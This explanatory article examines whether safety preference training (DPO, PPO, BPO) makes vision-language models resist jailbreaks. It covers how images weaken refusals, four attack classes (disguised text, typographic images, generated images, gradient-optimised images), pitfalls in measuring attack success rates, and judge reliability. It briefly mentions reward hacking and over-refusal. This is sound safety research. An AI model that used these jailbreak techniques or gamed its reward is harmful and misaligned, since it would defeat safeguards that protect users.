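# Does safety preference training make multimodal models harder to jailbreak?

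## Background: multimodal models, jailbreaks and preference training

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder so it can answer prompts that contain images and text. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get the harmful answer anyway. An attacker can put the request in the text, put it in the image, or split it between the two.

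Safety preference training is a defence that uses preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The chosen answer is typically a refusal or a harmless reply, and the rejected one gives the harmful help. Training makes the first kind of answer more likely relative to the second. It is an open question how well this protects a model against someone actively trying to get around it, and much of the difficulty comes from how images enter the model.

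### How a vision-language model is built

Many safety experiments run on versions of LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, assembled from two existing ones. Its image encoder is CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP divides an image into patches and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The language model is Vicuna, which reads text as tokens, meaning words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of its own, the embedding. Between them sits the projector, the layers that turn the image encoder's output into vectors the language model can read. In the first LLaVA the projector was a single matrix $W$:

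$$H_v = W Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ denotes the encoder's features and $H_v$ the projected vectors, each of which has the same dimension as a word embedding. The language model takes $H_v$ and the embeddings of the user's words as one sequence and generates its answer token by token.

The language model receives a picture as patch vectors, never as text tokens. Given a photograph of a street sign, it has learned to recover the wording from these vectors. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, a newer open model, where the patch vectors go into the language model's context like the embedding of any other token.

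Liu, Li and colleagues first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only $W$, on 595,000 image-caption pairs. They then trained $W$ and the language model together, with the encoder still frozen, on 158,000 questions and answers about images. GPT-4 had written these from captions and object positions, without access to the images. They cover conversation, detailed description and reasoning about a scene, but not refusal. The second stage therefore changes the weights that produce Vicuna's refusals, using data that only train it to answer. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work by Zong and colleagues in which this kind of tuning weakened the safety that a VLM inherits from its language model.

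LLaVA-1.5, the version that appears often in safety papers, replaces the matrix with a two-layer network and pairs Vicuna 1.5 with a CLIP encoder for 336-pixel images, according to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024). Qwen3-VL still uses the same three modules, and its two-layer network merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3-VL also sends features from several depths of the encoder directly into the language model, and *Counting Circuits* (2026) reports that they enter at the first three layers. Other model families differ more. *Pretraining of Medical Visual Encoders Toward Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes some designs in which learned queries extract a compressed summary of the image, and others that mix image and text inside many layers of the language model.

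### Why an image can get past a refusal

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest demonstration in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious questions, each paired with a harmless picture that is not needed to answer it. They gave LLaVA-1.5 the questions with the picture, without it, and with several substitutes for it, and had another language model judge whether each answer was safe.

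| Input | Unsafe answers, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe answers, LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.91% | 0.68% |
| Question and a caption, as text | 5.52% | 1.25% |
| Question and original image | 61.53% | 31.80% |
| Question and noisy image | 57.21% | 32.88% |
| Question and blank image | 56.87% | 38.51% |

A blank image depicts nothing, so its content cannot explain the failure. These models still refuse harmful requests sent as text alone, but the presence of image vectors is enough to disable much of that refusal. The gap is smaller on a second set of prompts that were already text jailbreaks, because an image adds less when the attack already works through text. On that set, the smaller model gave unsafe answers 12.73% of the time with text alone and 21.52% with an image.

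Liu, Shang and colleagues trace the effect to the model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes each next token. When they plotted these states in two dimensions, prompts with an image landed in a different region from prompts without one. On their account, the language model learned to refuse in the text region, and this does not carry over to the image region. The plot is weak evidence by itself, since any two kinds of input might land apart, but their intervention is better evidence. They estimated the direction in which an image moves the hidden states and subtracted it while the model was running. This cut unsafe answers on the original images from 61.53% to 3.15% without any training. The score on ScienceQA, a test of ordinary competence, fell from 68.03 to 66.14.

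Researchers disagree about what is lost in the shift. One view is that the model no longer detects the harm. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) reports, from a study of Qwen2-VL, that dangerous visual cues fail to reach the part of the language model's internal space that represents unsafe content, and that they fade further from layer to layer. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue that the model detects the harm but fails to refuse. Their harmful prompts stated the harm openly in the text. Inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, harmless prompts, refused prompts and successful jailbreaks formed three separable groups, and many of the harmful answers even contained safety warnings. They also measured how far each image pushed the model along the line from the average refused state to the average jailbroken state. Images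 pushed the model further in jailbroken prompts than in refused ones, and hardly at all in harmless ones.

Both accounts may be right for different inputs. A harmful request written in the text gives the language model plenty to recognise, but one that appears only in the picture may not. If the model still recognises the harm, training pairs only have to reconnect that recognition to refusal. If the harmful meaning has faded before the later layers, the model has little basis for distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Training it to refuse more would then probably make it refuse harmless requests too, which researchers call over-refusal.

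The architecture does not always produce this weakness. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a blank image to text requests and measured how often harmful requests produced harmful answers. The rate rose from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B, an open model, but fell from 18% to zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two other open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, showed no significant change. Models that became more cautious also refused more requests that sounded sensitive but were harmless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of these without the image and 63% with it. Refusals of harmless requests also rose by 29 percentage points on Qwen3-VL-8B, which anyone can download and run without an outside filter, and which gave harmful answers only 2% of the time before the image was added. The researchers could not inspect the hosted models, so the cause is uncertain. Still,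 LLaVA-1.5 starts from a very low level of safety on image prompts, so a result on it gives little indication of how much the same training would improve a newer model's safety.

### Four classes of attack

A black-box attack uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box attack also uses its weights and gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would change the result. The usual measure for both is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing a harmful answer.

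Disguised text is the oldest class of jailbreak and was first used against language models without vision. The attacker wraps the request in a fictional role or a misleading context, or translates it into a language that safety training barely covered. In a white-box variant, the attacker computes a string of tokens to add to the prompt. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys these methods. They change the form of a request but not its content, so their success shows that the model's refusal depends on form.

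Typographic attacks put the harmful words in an image and keep the text prompt harmless. They work because image encoders have learned to recognize written text. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) treats these attacks as a practical example of a general pattern, in which safety training on one type of input does not automatically extend to another. The model may refuse a typed sentence but comply when the same sentence appears in an image.

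A third class uses generated images that carry part of the meaning. The attacker has an image generator draw an object or activity, and the text refers to it without naming it. MM-SafetyBench, a common test set, contains such pictures, typographic ones, and combinations of the two (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *SPA-VL*). In these attacks, the picture's content has an effect beyond that of including a picture. When Wei, Li and colleagues covered generated images with decreasing amounts of noise, the ASR rose as the harmful content became easier to make out.

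Successful attacks of this class are also hard to interpret. Removing the harmful word from the text changes the text as well as the image, so an attack might succeed because of the milder wording. Abstract harms such as fraud are also hard to draw, so a model that answers may have missed the intended meaning, which is a different failure from understanding it and complying.

The fourth class of attack uses gradients to alter an image. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture, calculates how to change each pixel value to make a harmful answer more likely, and repeatedly makes small changes, often keeping the total change hard for a person to notice. This method suits images better than text because pixel values, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts. Li, Zhao and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues in which a single optimised image served as a universal jailbreak. They also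 describe attacks by Shayegani and colleagues that alter an image so that its encoding moves closer to that of harmful content.

An attacker who targets the encoder may not need access to the whole model. In their main preference-training experiments, Zhang, Chen and colleagues followed the common practice of freezing the encoder and updating only the projector and the language model. A frozen encoder gives exactly the same output for an altered image after safety training as before it, so any protection against such an attack has to come from what the later layers do with that output.

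The classes overlap in practice. Some attacks split a request between two inputs that are each harmless alone, and an attacker can combine an optimised image with a disguised prompt.

### From imitation to rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest way to teach refusal, trains a model to reproduce given answers. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, it raises the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, assigns to $y$, usually by minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. With a VLM, $x$ includes the image. SFT uses no rejected answers, so a harmful reply loses probability only because the target answer gains some.

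Supervised fine-tuning alone can greatly reduce unsafe answers. Liu and colleagues, for comparison with their own method, report that fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard, a dataset with 2,000 training images, cut its unsafe answers on VLSafe from 61.53% to 2.03% in one version and 0.23% in another. A near-zero score after preference training doesn't show that the preferences caused the improvement, since supervised fine-tuning can produce the same score on a fixed set of questions.

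Preference training adds the contrast. The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, goes through three steps, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out. Developers begin with SFT. They then have the model write two answers to each prompt, ask people (or another model) which is better, and fit a reward model to the verdicts. A reward model is a network that gives an answer a single score. The link between scores and verdicts is usually the Bradley–Terry model:

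$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ for prompt $x$. The function $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and if the reward for $a$ is one point higher, it is about 0.73. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward for a given prompt doesn't change it.

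In the last step the model trains against the reward, usually by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the weights towards

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and the model's own answers to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before this step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the new model's answers have drifted from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Without this penalty, the model could drift toward answers for which the reward model's scores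 are unreliable.

PPO takes a lot of computing resources, is often unstable, and is harder to use with images. Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, point out that PPO typically keeps four models in memory at once. They add that reward models which take images are more prone to reward hacking, where the trained model learns to give answers that score well without being better.

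### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective just given and observe that its best solution has a known form, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. Rearranged, this gives the reward in terms of the model:

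$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from two answers and two copies of the model:

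$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = \beta\,\big(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, which for a VLM means the image and the question together. The chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "winning") and the rejected answer is $y_l$ (for "losing"). The log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ is how far an answer's log-probability has moved from the reference model's. Subtracting the rejected answer's log-ratio from the chosen one's and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the scaled margin $m$. The loss is averaged over $\mathcal{D}$, which now holds the preference pairs with their prompts. As before, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\sigma$ the sigmoid. The number $\beta$ has the same role as in the PPO objective, but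 the penalty for drifting is no longer a separate term; *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as implicit in the use of the reference model.

Take one pair and set $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. Now suppose that training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 relative to the reference model and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5. In plain probabilities, the chosen answer has become about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about 148 times less likely. The scaled margin is

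$$0.1 \times \big(2 - (-5)\big) = 0.7$$

and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.7) \approx 0.403$.

DPO also weights each pair by how badly the model currently ranks it. The weight falls from $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ at the start to $\sigma(-0.7) \approx 0.33$ once the margin reaches 0.7, so a pair changes the model less as the model ranks it better. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting necessary because the language model could degenerate without it.

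### What the loss leaves open

The DPO loss can fall even when the model has not learned to refuse, because it measures change relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gave one refusal a log-probability of −40 and one harmful answer −20. (Such values are ordinary, because the log-probability of a whole answer is a sum over all its tokens.) After the training step in the example, they are −38 and −25. The loss has fallen to 0.403, as before, but the harmful answer is still more than 400,000 times as likely as the refusal.

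The same margin can also arise when both answers become less likely. If the chosen answer loses 1 and the rejected answer loses 8, the scaled margin is again 0.7, but the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. These might be better refusals, or the same harmful content in other words.

For jailbreaks, the larger gap is that the loss averages only over prompts in the training set $\mathcal{D}$. If an attacker replaces the image in one of those prompts with an altered version, the result is a new prompt with no term in the loss. The model might respond to it as it does to the original, or it might behave just like the reference model, and the training loss would be the same either way. The PPO objective has the same limitation, because it applies the reward and penalty only to responses to training prompts.

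In practice, training does generalise beyond its examples, and a model that has learned to refuse thousands of varied requests will refuse many new ones. How far it generalises has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the mathematics. The original experiments provide little evidence on this. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, in language models of up to 6 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved an attacker.

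Refusal will probably carry over unevenly across the four classes of attack. Typographic images resemble one another, so if the training pairs include some, refusal has a fair chance of carrying over to new ones. But a white-box attacker can compute a gradient-altered image against the finished model, after safety training, by searching for inputs the training failed to cover. To include such images in the training objective, developers would have to search for them during training as well, which is the idea behind adversarial training.

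## How robustness to jailbreaks is measured

Liu, Shang and colleagues found that adding a blank picture raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers to 57%. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, also gave LLaVA-1.5 harmful questions with unrelated pictures, but it gave harmful answers to only about 5.1% of the questions on illegal activity and 2.3% of those on hate speech. The two teams used different questions and scoring procedures. A claim that training reduced the attack success rate (ASR) therefore means little without details of how it was measured.

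### What the rate counts

With one answer per question, the ASR is a plain average. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, write it in essentially this form:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(y_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of test questions, $y_i$ is the model's answer to question $i$, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for any other. The hat marks an estimate, because researchers want the rate over all the requests an attacker might send but have only $N$ of them.

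The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is a little misleading, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, because most studies count goals rather than attacks. Each harmful request in the test set is one goal, and the rule for when a goal counts as achieved varies between studies. Two studies may both report an ASR even though one allows a single answer per goal and the other collects hundreds and counts the goal as achieved if any of them succeeds.

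Measured robustness also depends on how much access the attacker has. Li, Zhao and colleagues place a grey-box attacker between the black-box and white-box cases, with partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights. Someone who knows that a VLM uses a particular public image encoder is roughly in this position. A low ASR against black-box attacks does not measure how well the model would resist such a person.

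### Attempts and sample size

Suppose a safety-trained model gives no harmful answer in 200 attempts. If its true rate of harmful answers is $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.015$$

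A model that gives no harmful answers to 200 test questions could still answer about 1.5% of such requests harmfully. On a service that received 100,000 of these requests, that would mean about 1,500 harmful answers. If the test had only 50 questions, the rate could be 5.8%.

Repetition has a larger effect. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is

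$$1 - (1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The model is the same in both cases, and only the number of attempts differs. This calculation assumes that every request has the same 5% chance of success on each attempt. If 5% of requests always worked and the rest never did, ten attempts would still give 5%. The result therefore depends on how success is spread across requests, as Chouldechova and colleagues found when they sampled 49 answers per request from two Llama 2 chat models. The single-answer ASR stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as sampling became more random, because more requests moved from practically no chance of success to a small one.

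Chouldechova and colleagues also reexamined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and GCG, a white-box attack on text prompts, scored 31%. The 89% score was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG's was based on a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two scores can't be used to determine which attack is better. In another check, they sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88%, although with a different judge.

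Small differences between models or defences need similar caution. Tian and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-235B on 202 questions and measured an ASR of 36.1%, with a margin of error of about 6.6 points either way. When they put an edited image into the conversation before the harmful question, the ASR was 32.6%, a difference of only seven questions.

### What the common test sets contain

MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, each paired with three images, for 5,040 question-image pairs. GPT-4 wrote the questions from descriptions of uses that OpenAI's policy forbids. Liu, Zhu and colleagues took a key phrase from each question and turned it into a generated picture, a typographic image and a combination of the two. They then removed the phrase from the text. The benchmark covers two of the four attack classes, and its results for LLaVA-1.5-7B differ sharply between them. The table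 shows their results averaged within two groups of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Text only | Generated image | Typographic image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight on direct harm, such as fraud or malware | 11.4% | 16.1% | 55.2% | 55.6% |
| Five on politics, government decisions and legal, financial or health advice | 88.4% | 92.2% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| All thirteen | 41.0% | 45.4% | 71.5% | 72.1% |

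Nearly all the added vulnerability in the first row comes from the typographic images. The second row includes legal, financial and health questions, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge are typically not harmful in themselves. They included them because a model may lack the expertise to answer safely. The five scenarios in this row hold 708 of the 1,680 questions. If every answer to them counted as a successful attack, a model that refused everything in the other eight scenarios would still have an attack success rate of 42%. Training it to refuse questions about savings or symptoms would make that rate much lower, but most users would call that over-refusal.

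Chouldechova and colleagues make the same criticism of a different set of 160 prompts, whose supposedly harmful items included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They argue that such a test does not measure safety at all.

Researchers still use MM-SafetyBench. Tian and colleagues used a random sample of 202 of its questions, and seven recent open models had ASRs between 34% and 54% when they answered directly. Without a breakdown by scenario, one can't tell how much of that was dangerous help rather than ordinary advice. *SGM* (2025) notes that the benchmark has no reference answers, so each study has to supply its own standard of harm. *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (October 2026) uses only questions from the benchmark's eight scenarios on direct harm. It replaces the typographic and generated pictures with web images and stylised versions of them, in a new set of 400 pairs.

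FigStep is a purely typographic attack that needs only a single turn and black-box access. In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) tested it with SafeBench, a set of 500 questions they built, 50 on each of ten topics. There is also a reduced version with 50 questions in total. The average ASR on six open VLMs was 82.5%. The paper recommends the attack as a baseline for testing whether safety carries over from text to images, and it suits that purpose because it takes little compute and needs no gradients.

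JailbreakV-28K, from *JailBreakV* (2024), mainly tests disguised text. It pairs images with jailbreaks developed for language models, and adds some image-based attacks. A model can fail on it for reasons that have little to do with vision.

AdvBench, from 2023, is a list of harmful text requests that researchers often use as goals for attacks such as GCG. HarmBench, from 2024, has 510 harmful requests, 400 in text alone and 110 that combine text with an image, along with a classifier for judging the answers. Both lists supply requests rather than attacks, so the class of attack depends on how researchers use them. Sending the text requests to a VLM without an image tests the refusals it inherited from its language model.

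A jailbreak test that includes an image doesn't necessarily test vision. If the text already reveals what the image shows, a model can refuse based on the text alone. VLSBench addresses this problem.

### How reliable the judges are

The simplest judge searches each answer for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any answer without one as a jailbreak. Some studies instead use safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, which are trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Others prompt a general model such as GPT-4 with instructions for judging each answer. Human labels are the standard against which all these methods are measured, but they cost too much for most experiments.

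*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the options on 100 answers to requests from AdvBench, about half of them jailbreaks. Three experts labelled each answer, with 95% agreement. *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Tan, Hu and Lee, 2026) is the study that most resembles VLM safety testing. It compares human labels for 2,869 answers from 20 VLMs with a majority vote of three classifiers.

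| Judge | Answers | Result against human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 100 answers, AdvBench requests | About 80% agreement; flagged 23% of harmless answers |
| Llama Guard | Same | About 80% agreement |
| GPT-4 | Same | 88% agreement |
| Vote of three classifiers | VLM answers to harmful requests | Flagged 10.0% of harmless answers; missed 18.3% of harmful ones |
| Vote of three classifiers | VLM answers to harmless requests on sensitive topics | Flagged 23.4% of harmless answers; missed 42.2% of harmful ones |

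People found 45 harmful answers among 1,435 responses to the harmless requests, while the classifiers flagged 352. Given the classifiers' miss rate, they caught about 26 of the 45, so more than nine in ten of the flagged answers were false alarms.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much bleaker result, based on 6,642 human labels of answers from four language models under five attack conditions. On a balanced sample, the automated judges' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. For answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on one model to 58% on another. Agreement between judges was little help in identifying correct verdicts, because on some requests they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

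However, the labellers saw only answers that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This excluded clear refusals, which are easy to classify, so the result shows that judges are right only half the time on difficult answers, not overall. The problem is still serious because these answers inflate an ASR. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers, about 22%, as harmful.

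The definition of harm also varies. Those labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. Gong and colleagues define an unsafe answer as one that satisfies the intention behind the request. Useless instructions for a dangerous task could therefore count as a successful jailbreak under the first definition but not the second.

Judge errors distort comparisons between a model before and after training. Let $\alpha$ be the true rate of harmful answers, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result for one answer per request as

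$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

The error rates that Tan and colleagues found on harmful requests correspond to a TPR of about 0.82 and an FPR of 0.10. With those rates, if training cut the true ASR from 50% to 2%, a 25-fold reduction, the measured ASR would fall from about 46% to 11%, a fourfold reduction.

The error can also run in the other direction, because training changes how a model writes, which may change the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that both give harmful answers half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on each still produces ASRs of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. In a real case they mention, judges frequently mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely for harm. A before-and-after comparison is most reliable when people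 have checked a sample of answers from both versions of the model.

### Refusals and harmful answers are separate counts

Some studies report how often a model refuses harmful requests, but not every other response is harmful. The model might misread the image, change the subject or reply with general information. If a model responds to 100 harmful requests with 60 refusals, 25 other harmless responses and 15 harmful answers, its refusal rate is 60% and its harm rate is 15%. Training that turned those 25 harmless responses into refusals would raise the refusal rate to 85% but leave the harm rate at 15%.

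Phrase matching can also mistake a harmful answer for a refusal if the answer includes a warning. Tan and colleagues saw Gemma 3 12B acknowledge that a request was dangerous, give the harmful content and attach a disclaimer. The refusal list they used includes "illegal" and "unethical", so an answer that opens by calling an activity illegal and then explains how to do it would count as a refusal.

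### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

A fixed test set makes models easy to compare because each one gets the same inputs. But the 1.5% limit after 200 failed attempts applies only to more inputs of the same kind. For example, Tan and colleagues wrote harmful requests over unrelated pictures and sent them to Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.0% to 2.5%. When they placed the requests in short comics and had the model complete the story, the most effective of five comic formats had an ASR of 74.5%. At least one format worked for 93.5% of the requests.

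The comics were new, but they were no more adaptive than the older test, since the researchers didn't redesign them for each model. The image wasn't always necessary. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a text version of the story worked for 87.5% of requests, compared with 90.0% for the comic. The low score on text over pictures was a poor predictor of how the model would respond to another format.

A fixed test set is an even weaker measure of robustness when it resembles the training data. MM-SafetyBench's typographic images all show black text on a white background in one font size. A model trained on similar images may learn to refuse requests that look like this, which would improve its score even if handwritten or coloured text still jailbreaks it.

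Gradient-altered images can give misleading test results if researchers computed them on the original model, even with full white-box access. Safety training changes the weights, so the old images become a transfer attack, meaning an attack computed on one model and used on another. If they fail, that shows only that the training stopped those particular images. An attacker with the new weights would compute new ones.

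In an adaptive attack, the attacker works against the defended model and changes the method in response to the defence. One success proves that a weakness exists, but failure is harder to interpret because a better search might have succeeded. Studies therefore need to report how long the attacker searched and what access the attacker had. Withstanding a serious adaptive attack is still a much harder test than refusing 500 old questions.

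Longer searches also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who collects 100 independent harmless answers has a 63% chance of at least one false success. Some attacks use the judge's verdicts to guide the search, which can steer them towards answers that the judge wrongly flags. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as the attacks ran longer. The Best-of-N attack, which tries many random variants of a request (up to 10,000 in this study), had the highest ASR in one comparison and the lowest after a correction for false successes.

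The correction multiplies the attack success rate by the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful. It ignores harmful answers that the judge missed, so the corrected figure can be too low. In an adaptive test, the simplest remedy is to have people read the answers counted as successes.

### Over-refusal and general ability

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so a safety evaluation also needs to test whether the model answers harmless requests. The most useful harmless requests resemble the harmful ones in topic and form, because safety training is more likely to make a model refuse a harmless question about medication than one about the weather.

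The comic test, ComicJailbreak, measures both successful jailbreaks and refusals of harmless requests. Tan and colleagues took 200 harmful and 100 harmless requests in ten categories and fitted them to five comic formats where the wording allowed, producing 1,167 comics. A harmful request counts as a successful attack if any of its comics jailbreaks the model, and a harmless request counts as refused if the model refuses any of its comics. The researchers detect these refusals by matching phrases in the first sentence of the model's response.

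| Model | Harmful requests with at least one success | Harmless requests with at least one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 18.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.0% | 16.0% |

Judged by the first column alone, GPT-5 mini is the safest of these models by a wide margin, but it also refuses a quarter of the harmless requests at least once. Kimi K2.5 does badly on both measures, so often refusing harmless requests doesn't guarantee protection. The format of a harmless request also affects how often it is refused. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 28% of the harmless requests as plain text, and between 35% and 49% when the words appeared over an unrelated picture.

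Tan and colleagues then added two defences that don't require retraining. AdaShield puts a safety instruction before the request, and Attack-as-Defense combines such an instruction with changes to the image. Successful attacks on Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct fell by more than 80%. But refusals of harmless requests, which the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure, rose from zero to more than 80%.

In other benchmarks, whether a request is safe depends on the situation. *Multimodal Situational Safety* (2024) has 1,960 pairs of images and requests, half of them safe and half unsafe, and reports accuracy over both. A model that treated everything as unsafe would score 50%. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) has a separate set that tests for excessive caution, and its unsafe cases combine an image and a text that are each harmless alone. Such tests matter especially for preference training,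 because a model can learn from the training data to refuse questions based on their wording, and then refuse harmless requests with the same wording.

A model can also have a low ASR because it lacks ability. A VLM that can't read the words in a picture will fail to follow a typographic attack, and a model damaged by training may produce nonsense that no judge would call harmful. Tan and colleagues found that larger models in a family tended to be easier to attack, although the ASR for Qwen2.5-VL was slightly lower for the 72B model (86.5%) than for the 7B model (90.0%). Researchers therefore need to run standard tests of reading, reasoning and image understanding on the same version of the model that they attack. If the ASR falls and those scores don't, the model has probably learned to withhold harmful help, but if both fall, it may just have become less capable.

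## BPO: preference pairs built from a model's own errors

Bootstrapped Preference Optimisation (BPO) trains a VLM to prefer correct answers about an image over the kinds of mistakes the model itself tends to make. Pi and colleagues designed it in 2024 to reduce hallucination, which in a VLM mostly means describing things that aren't in the picture. They didn't design it to prevent jailbreaks, and they list malicious inputs among the issues they left unresolved. Their results are therefore evidence about a training signal but not direct evidence about attacks. The method is still relevant because anyone building safety pairs must also choose where the good and bad answers come from.

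### How BPO makes its pairs

Pi and colleagues attribute hallucination to the order in which a VLM learns. Its language model trains first on an enormous amount of text, and only later on a much smaller amount of text paired with images. When the image gives weak evidence, the model relies on patterns it learned from text. For example, as they added noise to the image features of a bear picture, the word "bear" became less likely, while words such as "person" and "man" became more likely and eventually overtook it.

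BPO takes its chosen answers from existing data, so it required no new labeling. Pi and colleagues sampled about 168,000 answers, in roughly equal shares, from three public datasets: detailed captions by GPT-4V, questions about images that contain a lot of text, and LLaVA's original instruction data.

BPO produces the rejected answers in two ways. Image-weakened prompting adds random noise to CLIP's image features before LLaVA answers the question. Enough of the image survives to keep the answer on topic, but the model fills the gaps with objects that are common in text. Error injection gives Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, the question and the annotated answer without the image, and instructs it to change some details while keeping the result plausible. One example in the prompt changes a wristwatch with a circular face and a black strap into one with a rectangular face and a brown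 strap.

So only the rejected half of each pair is a bootstrapped signal, produced with the help of the model being trained. In the noise-based pairs, the chosen and rejected answers come from different sources, so DPO could widen the margin between them by favouring one source's style. Pairs with injected errors largely avoid this problem because the rejected answer keeps most of the original wording. However, Vicuna adds the errors without access to the picture, so a detail it adds might happen to be true. Pi and colleagues did not filter out low-quality pairs.

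BPO trains the model with ordinary DPO, using the original LLaVA-1.5 as the reference model. It updates a small set of added weights (LoRA), and training the 7B model took about 17 hours on eight GPUs.

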